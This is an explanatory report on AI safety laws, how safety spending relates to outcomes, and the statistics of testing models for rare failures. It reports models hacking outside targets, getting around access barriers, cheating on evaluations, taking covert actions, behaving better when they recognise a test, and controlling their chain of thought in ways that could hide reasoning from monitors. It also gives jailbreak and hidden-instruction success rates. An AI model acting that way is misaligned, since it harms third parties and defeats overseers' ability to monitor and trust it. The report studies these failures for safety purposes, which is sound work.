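New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like SB 53. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both California and New York as requiring published frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks. The third is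 presumably Illinois, with SB 315. If its law resembles the other two, it regulates the safety process but lets each company decide how much to spend.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the people who check AI companies. SB 813 would let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies in return for some protection in lawsuits. Those bodies could require a minimum testing budget, but the bill doesn't set one. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. That would be useful if companies had to have their compute figures audited, but the bill doesn't require companies to produce those figures.

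The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, according to press reports at the time, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" under the accord, and it presents its four pilots as supporting that commitment. An auditor could find that the controls exist and work without asking what share of resources goes to safety.

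| Rule | Safety budget or share required? | Spending made public? | Adequate resources required? | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | No | No | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Risk assessment, evaluations and reports to the regulator |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | A published framework, model reports and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | A published framework and incident reports |
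| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Probably not | Unconfirmed | Probably a published framework |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No | No | Left to the certifying bodies | Voluntary certification |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | No | No | Enrolment and oversight of AI auditors |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

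Proposals for US federal law mostly extend the same approach. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would turn the California and New York model into national law. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a single official at the Commerce Department, so no state could step in if that official did nothing.

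Anthropic proposes stronger rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports, and the government could block dangerous releases. Although research spending helps determine which companies the rules cover, Anthropic's summary of the proposal includes no requirement to report how much of that spending goes to safety.

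## Does more spending make AI systems safer?

Safety work can make a model fail less often, and some of it costs little. But public evidence doesn't show how much safer a company's models become when its safety budget grows, because companies rarely publish both the spending and the results for the same piece of work. Most comparisons are between models that differ in many ways besides safety effort. If a newer model fails less often than an older one, the cause may be extra spending, better methods, greater general ability, or a test that happens to suit the newer model.

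### Safeguards that take longer to break

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts attack companies' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. They still succeeded, as they had with every system AISI had tested. At $150 per hour, seven hours of expert time costs about $1,050, which many attackers could afford, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

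AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. Its opinion carries some weight because it has worked with the leading developers, but it gives no spending figures that would let anyone check this conclusion. The two systems may also come from different companies with different engineers.

AISI's tests of a single model are more informative. Its experts took much longer to break the model's safeguards against biological misuse than those against other misuse. Because this was all one model, differences in company, release date or general ability can't explain the gap. Biology is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, which fits AISI's conclusion. However, AISI notes that requests with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without harming ordinary customers. The same effort might therefore achieve more in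 biology than in hacking, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

### A large improvement at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models did office tasks with email, web browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

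| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

How much of the improvement to attribute to the new model depends on the order of the changes. If OpenAI had first given Sol the policy and then replaced Sol with Astra, the policy would have removed 10.8 percentage points and the new model 5.0. In the opposite order, the new model would have removed 15.4 points and the policy 0.4. A manager could defend either split when reporting what each item in the safety budget achieved. Writing the policy presumably cost far less than changing how the model was trained, but OpenAI gives no cost for either.

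Astra is also more capable than Sol, which might make it more careful. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra is less capable than Sol and had a lower failure rate (13.5% without the policy). OpenAI says it made alignment improvements throughout Astra's training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company can tell which ones mattered.

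Astra also did better than Sol in other OpenAI tests. When the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built that test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In the simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34.

AISI found the opposite in an external test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did, for example by slipping malicious code into open-source software. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its behaviour. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2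 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. As with the confirmation policy, a few sentences of instructions made a large difference at almost no cost.

### An experiment with automated researchers

Experiments that start with one model and change only its training give better evidence of cause and effect. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such experiments, run as part of an Anthropic research programme, on ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting flaws in a goal, and concealing uncertainty.

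For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and then see the resulting scores before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

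A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a model that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

In this setting, more effort produced safer behaviour. For all ten failures, scores rose as the search went on. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

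It was also cheap, since an agent cost about $4 per hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips for training. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 per hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose methods for seven of the failures. That comes to at most $33,600, or $4,800 per failure. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

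The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

What the agents worked on mattered as well as how much work they did. When they worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, and larger training sets didn't raise the scores. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was training the model to score well on that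 audit, so the small gap doesn't mean that most of Anthropic's training was wasted.

The methods probably also made the model less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

People also already knew how to measure these failures. An agent can't improve a score that doesn't exist, so the experiment gives little evidence about the cost of dealing with a new kind of failure. Finding the failure and building a good test for it may well be the expensive part.

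### Safer behaviour that is harder to monitor

One kind of safety can improve while another gets worse. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, was less useful than Sol's for detecting misbehaviour. Astra tended to write less and leave out the evidence a monitor needs.

Astra also had more control than Sol over its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following odd rules about what they wrote there, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model with this ability could more easily hide its reasoning from a monitor. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

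OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is fairly confident that it didn't directly train Astra to change what it wrote. It found that the change accompanied Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. If that ability explains the change, capability work could keep weakening this safeguard even while the company spends more on monitoring.

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and one designed for a sabotage test caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable in the same test and sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

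Suppose a model takes 100 serious unauthorised actions in a month and the monitors catch 90%, leaving 10 undetected. If its successor takes 50 in a month but the monitors catch 70%, 15 go undetected. The successor behaves better, but the company misses more serious unauthorised actions than before.

Weaker monitoring could also make a model look safer than it is. In the simulation of programming tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly from the chain of thought. If its monitor was less than half as likely to notice a serious action by Astra as one by Sol, Astra could have taken as many serious actions as Sol, even though the number of flags fell from 73 to 34. There is no evidence that the monitor's detection rate fell that much, but the two counts are comparable only if it works equally well on both models. The test with office tasks is probably less affected because it counted outcomes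 such as unauthorised purchases.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

A company can also appear to make progress on safety without doing any extra safety work. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capability. A developer could therefore credit its safety programme with higher scores that came from a bigger training run.

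Later evidence suggests that this doesn't apply to every kind of safety. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on difficult science questions and their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097), so developers can't count on more capable models to resist attacks without extra work. The automated researchers also improved safety scores without making the models more capable overall. However, neither study repeated the 2024 comparison across many benchmarks with current models.

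A developer can partly correct for this by estimating how much improvement to expect from capability alone. Suppose a safety score has usually risen by 2 points for each point on a capability index. If a new model is 5 points more capable and its safety score rises by 12, the developer should have expected 10 of those points anyway. Only the other 2 points could be evidence that the safety programme worked.

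### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available by 3 June.

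| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index mostly measures process. Only about five of the 37 indicators directly measure how models behaved, namely four sets of benchmark results and a record of major incidents. Most of the others cover things like published policies, whistleblower protection and the use of outside testers, and none of the 37 measures the size of the safety budget.

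It also rewards openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the top five in the table. Taking part is one of the indicators, and the answers gave the reviewers more evidence. Openness is valuable, but a company that says little could have better safety practices than its grade suggests.

Events soon showed that a company with relatively good practices can still have unsafe systems. Anthropic led in five of the six areas and OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment. Yet both companies disclosed in July that their agents had hacked other organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The companies with failing grades were not necessarily safer. They may have had less capable agents or looked less hard for incidents.

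### Why companies are hard to compare

No published study appears to have compared safety spending with failure rates across AI companies, though that comparison would be the most direct evidence. Public spending figures are too few and too inconsistent to do it well.

Comparable failure rates are easier to get. AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to cheat in hacking evaluations, according to The Decoder. The rates were 11.4% to 14.1% for the three OpenAI models, and 9.1% and 7.8% for the two from Anthropic. But neither company has said what it spent to prevent this kind of cheating, and two companies aren't enough to establish a pattern.

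Even with figures from all nine companies in the index, a correlation between spending and failures would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even a significant correlation wouldn't show which caused which. Companies spend more after something goes wrong, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, so high spending could accompany high failure rates even if the extra spending reduced failures.

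To test whether more spending makes its models safer, a developer could make several copies of a partly trained model, give each a different safety training budget, and have outsiders evaluate them without knowing which copy had which budget. Repeating the experiment with different training methods would show whether the money or the choice of method made the difference.

### Outcome measures to report beside spending

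Until someone does that, companies could at least publish a few outcome measures alongside their spending. Each measure has a weakness, so they are more useful together.

| Measure | What the company would report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at fixed testing effort | Percentage of attacks that succeed when every model faces the same testers, tools and hours | Developers can train their models to pass a familiar test |
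| Expert hours per serious fault | Hours spent attacking the model, divided by the serious faults found | It depends on the experts' skill, and a few faults give a very uncertain average |
| Detection rate | Percentage of deliberately planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot |
| Serious incidents in use | Incidents per million hours of agent activity | Companies that don't look for incidents will report fewer |
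| Wrongful refusals | Percentage of legitimate requests that the model refuses | It measures a side effect of safety work, so it is useful only alongside the others |

The failure rate is the easiest measure to compare, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks are equally hard for both models to resist. In one OpenAI test, Astra resisted 97.3% of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, and Sol resisted only 5.8%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to get past earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. That makes Astra's score more credible, but the comparison with Sol is still unfair.

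The company also has to say how many attempts the attackers had. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems, estimated that attackers using hidden instructions would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt. Both figures would be accurate, but a company could make its system look safer by publishing only the per-attempt figure.

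Expert hours per fault are closer to the effort an attacker would need, but luck has a large effect on a single search. If experts have the same chance of success in every hour and find their first fault after seven hours, the true average could plausibly be from 2 to 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). AISI's two times therefore suggest that the second system was harder to break, but they are weaker evidence that it was exactly 40 times harder.

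Astra's failure rate alone did not reveal the problem with its chain of thought, but detection rates would have. Incident counts cover failures that nobody thought to test for, but a company reporting them needs to describe how it searched. Anthropic found its own hacking incidents only by going back through its evaluation runs, and a company that reviewed none of its runs could have reported zero incidents.

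Wrongful refusals belong on the list because a model that refuses everything would pass most safety tests. OpenAI notes that some of the higher scores for resisting attacks from GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, may be because the model tends to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

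## How much testing does a given level of confidence need?

A model that passes every test may still fail in use, because customers will put it in far more situations than the testers did. A developer can calculate how many trials without a failure it needs, but it first has to decide what failure rate it can accept. On a service with 10 million chats a day, one failure per million chats means ten failures a day. That rate may be tolerable for rude replies, but not for working nerve agent recipes.

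### From a failure rate to a number of trials

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

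Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a model with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular model is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the developer was to build a bad model.

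The rule helps in interpreting published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. If Astra's result came from 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, while with 1,000 runs it could be only as high as 0.3%.

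One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A developer that sees one failure in 3,000 runs and doesn't change the model would need about 1,700 more runs without a failure to bring the limit back to one in a thousand.

### What two limits would cost

To bound a chat model's failure rate at one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million chats without a failure. At two cents per chat, including automated grading, the test would cost $60,000. Paying people $20 per hour to read the replies, at a minute each, would add $1 million.

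The automated grader makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of real failures, the upper limit supported by 3 million apparently clean chats rises to 1.25 failures per million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, someone has to check 300 false alarms before calling the test clean.

For an agent that works on long tasks, establishing a failure-rate limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At $50 per run (another assumption), the test costs $150,000. If each run lasts eight hours and the developer has enough computers for 500 runs at a time, the test takes two days.

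| Accepted failure rate | Clean trials needed | Chats at $0.02 | Agent runs at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $60,000 | $150 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $60 million | $150 billion |

A large developer could afford enough chat testing to establish a limit of one in a million for every release. Establishing the same limit for the agent would cost more than the $100 million training run in the earlier hypothetical budget, so the developer would have to accept a weaker limit or find another kind of evidence.

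These figures also assume that the test finds no failures. A model that fails on average once in a million chats has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 3 million chats without a failure. A model three times safer passes only 37% of the time, and one ten times safer passes 74% of the time. A developer that wants to pass reliably therefore has to build a model much safer than the limit it hopes to demonstrate.

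### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Regulators wanted the computers in passenger aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that nobody could establish such a rate by testing. If an observer starts with no knowledge of how reliable a program is, and it then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

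t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The formula gives little confidence when a product's use grows quickly. If a model gets through 3 million clean test chats and then serves 10 million on its first day, the chance of a clean first day is 3/13, or 23%. An observer could be more optimistic if they had good reasons other than the test results to expect a safe model.

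Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found most of them weak. One is a good track record. If a company's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no other knowledge, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful releases, the eleventh still has an 8% chance of failing. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

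Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, reaching the 130th failure took nearly 12 times as much running time as reaching the 40th, but the average time between failures grew only 3.7-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

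Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

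Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to cause about 96 deaths to give a sample that precise. Showing that cars are 20% safer than people takes longer still. If λ₀ is the old failure rate and λ₁ the new one, the distance needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The test requires about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet.

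The formula also works for AI models. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and its successor fails 20% less often. Demonstrating the improvement would take about 124,000 runs, or $6.2 million at $50 each. That is 41 times the cost of showing that the new agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A company that claims, after a few thousand runs, to have modestly reduced the rate of a rare failure has probably not tested enough to know.

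AI developers can test faster than carmakers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 3 million chats could take only hours. Both can also do enough testing to check for common failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or two months of driving for their fleet, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. But adding more computers doesn't make an AI developer's tests resemble real use.

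### Users who look for failures

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent, random draw from the situations the model will encounter. Test sets rarely meet this assumption. If a developer produces 3 million replies by running 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each, and failures depend entirely on the prompt, it has tested only 3,000 cases. If it sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is one prompt in a thousand, however many times it runs each prompt.

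Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose their prompts at random. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary chats may be easy to cause on purpose, and after someone publishes a method, others copy it.

As with Gray Swan's figures, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's automated tests, but an attacker with the same odds each time would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. A real attacker would also learn from each failure. OpenAI partly allows for this by testing Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, but the result depends on how good those attackers are.

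### New uses and new versions

A test on last month's traffic may be a poor guide to next month's failure rate. Suppose that 1% of a model's work consists of agent tasks, which fail once in 20,000, and the rest never fails. The overall failure rate is one in 2 million. If agent tasks grow to 20% of the work, the overall rate rises to one in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A test of 3 million random cases from the original mix would include only about 30,000 agent tasks, and there would be a 22% chance that none of them failed.

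Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero with each new version of the model, so a developer that updates its agent monthly would have to pay the $150,000 twelve times a year. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

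An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests that this may not be too strict, even when the change is small. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging their work. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%. After some further training in skills such as programming, the rate rose to 0.8%. This was still far below the original rate, but anyone relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the failure rate by more than half.

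### Models that recognise a test

Unlike cars, language models sometimes behave more carefully because they are being tested. The same experiment measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

| Model | Training between the two measurements | Mentioned a test before | Mentioned a test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Against covert actions | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | Against covert actions | 0.9% | 5.5% |
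| Experimental OpenAI model | Capabilities only | 2.0% | 20.6% |

The last row is the most worrying for testers, because that training run included no safety training. Apollo Research concludes that later models may recognise tests far more often. It also altered the circumstances of the test and found that o3 took fewer covert actions because it reasoned about being tested. Some of the improvement from the safety training may therefore appear only in tests.

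Newer results suggest that the problem has grown. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment when it examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When Anthropic suppressed one of the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more.

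A model's writing also doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This figure can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, which count only written remarks and come from different tests.

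If a model recognised 29% of tests and always behaved well in them, only 2,130 of 3,000 clean runs would be informative. The limit would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 710. That is a small loss, but the recognised tests may be the ones that matter. Mythos Preview showed clear written signs of suspicion mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at testing. If a model recognises every scenario in which it could do serious harm, a developer could run 3 million of them and learn nothing about how it behaves when the opportunity is real.

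Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Repeating a test that the model recognises as a test won't establish it either. The developer has to spend money on making the test more realistic, or on checking the results against what the model does in actual use.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

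A developer can learn more from each prompt than whether it caused a failure. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that produces a refusal today might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample of prompts grow fairly predictably as the sample gets larger.

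The method uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the most dangerous prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to the number of prompts they expect after deployment.

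Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and the worst in a million would have about one in 340. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found no failures.

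Measuring probabilities as low as 10⁻⁸ by generating replies would take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing a specific harmful sentence and calculating its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word fragment, which takes a single pass through the network.

They tried the method on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give false reassurance. Across all the test sizes, the method's forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

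The method also worked reasonably well on power-seeking and other misaligned choices. But those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision. If a developer forecasts one failure per million chats, the true rate could easily be one in 100,000. The forecasts covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to 10 million chats a day is an increase of four. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue beyond that range but lacked the resources to check. They assumed that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so the method doesn't account for new uses or for attackers who adapt. It also doesn't help if the model recognises the test.

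The method suits chats better than agents. A developer can directly calculate the probability of a single harmful sentence, but an agent can misuse its access in too many ways to list over an eight-hour task, so the developer would have to run each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $5 million at $50 per run. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts that early samples show to be harmless. They also propose applying the forecasts to live traffic, where the prompts are real and the developer can update the forecasts as use grows.

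### When to stop testing

No amount of testing brings the limit to zero, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop. A sensible one is to keep testing until another round would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

We can work this out for a simple case using Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Suppose each round consists of n runs, the model has passed k rounds without a failure, and the developer had no idea beforehand how reliable it was. The expected failure rate is then 1/(kn). If customers will run M tasks and each failure costs h, the expected loss from releasing the model now is Mh/(kn).

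Another round has a k/(k + 1) chance of being clean, which would lower the expected rate to 1/((k + 1)n). Otherwise it finds the fault, and the developer fixes it. Assuming that the fix works perfectly, the round is expected to avert a loss of

(Mh/n) × (1/k − k/(k + 1)²)

Each round of testing for the agent from before takes 3,000 runs and costs $150,000. Suppose customers will run a million tasks before the next version replaces it, and each failure does $10,000 of damage.

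| Clean rounds so far | Chance that the next round finds a fault | Loss the next round is expected to avert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 33% | $926,000 |
| 3 | 25% | $486,000 |
| 4 | 20% | $300,000 |
| 5 | 17% | $204,000 |
| 6 | 14% | $147,000 |

The developer should stop after six clean rounds, when it has spent $900,000 and reached a limit of one failure in 6,000 runs. The value of each round falls quickly because later rounds are less likely to find a failure, and any failure they find is rarer and would have done less damage.

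Delay affects how many rounds are worth running more than the price of the runs does. If each round holds up the release by two days, and a week's delay costs $5 million as in the earlier budget, the total cost of a round is almost $1.6 million, and the developer should stop after two rounds. It could avoid much of the delay by renting more computers and running the rounds at the same time.

More severe harm justifies more testing, but not proportionally more. If rounds caused no delay and each failure did $1 million of damage instead of $10,000, the developer should run 66 rounds instead of six, which is 11 times as much testing for 100 times the damage.

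All these figures depend on guesses about damage and assume complete ignorance at the start. They also apply to only one kind of test, so they don't set a whole safety budget. When another round of the same test is no longer worth its cost, a different test, such as $150,000 of expert red-teaming, may well be worth it.

The developer can also reduce M by starting with a pilot. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars because some uncertainty will remain after any test. If the agent's first customers ran only 10,000 tasks, the expected loss after one clean round would be about $33,000, so a second round would not be worth $150,000. The pilot would also add 10,000 trials under real conditions, if the developer monitored them closely enough to notice a failure.

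## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

To set its whole safety budget, a company has to weigh its safety spending against the losses it hopes to avoid. The usual economic method is to minimise the sum of that spending and the loss the company still expects afterwards.

### The simplest model

Let S be the spending on safety, L the loss if a disaster happens, and p(S) the chance of the disaster at that level of spending. The company chooses S to minimise

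S + p(S) × L

Suppose the chance starts at p₀ and each extra dollar reduces it by the same proportion, so that p(S) = p₀e^(−kS), where k measures how effective the spending is. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. At that point k × p₀ × L × e^(−kS) = 1, which gives

S* = ln(k p₀ L) / k

This holds if k p₀ L is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, and the best budget is zero.

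Suppose a company that does no safety work has a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If every $100 million of safety work halves that chance, the best budget is about $279 million, which reduces the chance to 0.14% and the expected loss to $144 million. The total cost, including both safety work and expected loss, falls from $1 billion to $424 million. A budget of $279 million would pay for about 20 weeks of Anthropic's safety compute at the rate estimated earlier for July 2026.

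All three inputs are invented, so it's worth seeing what happens when each is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Input | Best budget if it is ten times lower | Best budget in the example | Best budget if it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of disaster (1%) | Zero | $279 million | $612 million |
| Size of the loss ($100 billion) | Zero | $279 million | $612 million |
| Cost of halving the chance ($100 million) | $61 million | $279 million | Zero |

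The best budget depends only on the chance multiplied by the loss. Doubling either one adds exactly $100 million to the budget, which pays for one more halving of the risk and brings the expected loss back to what it was. If the product is ten times as large, the best budget therefore only about doubles.

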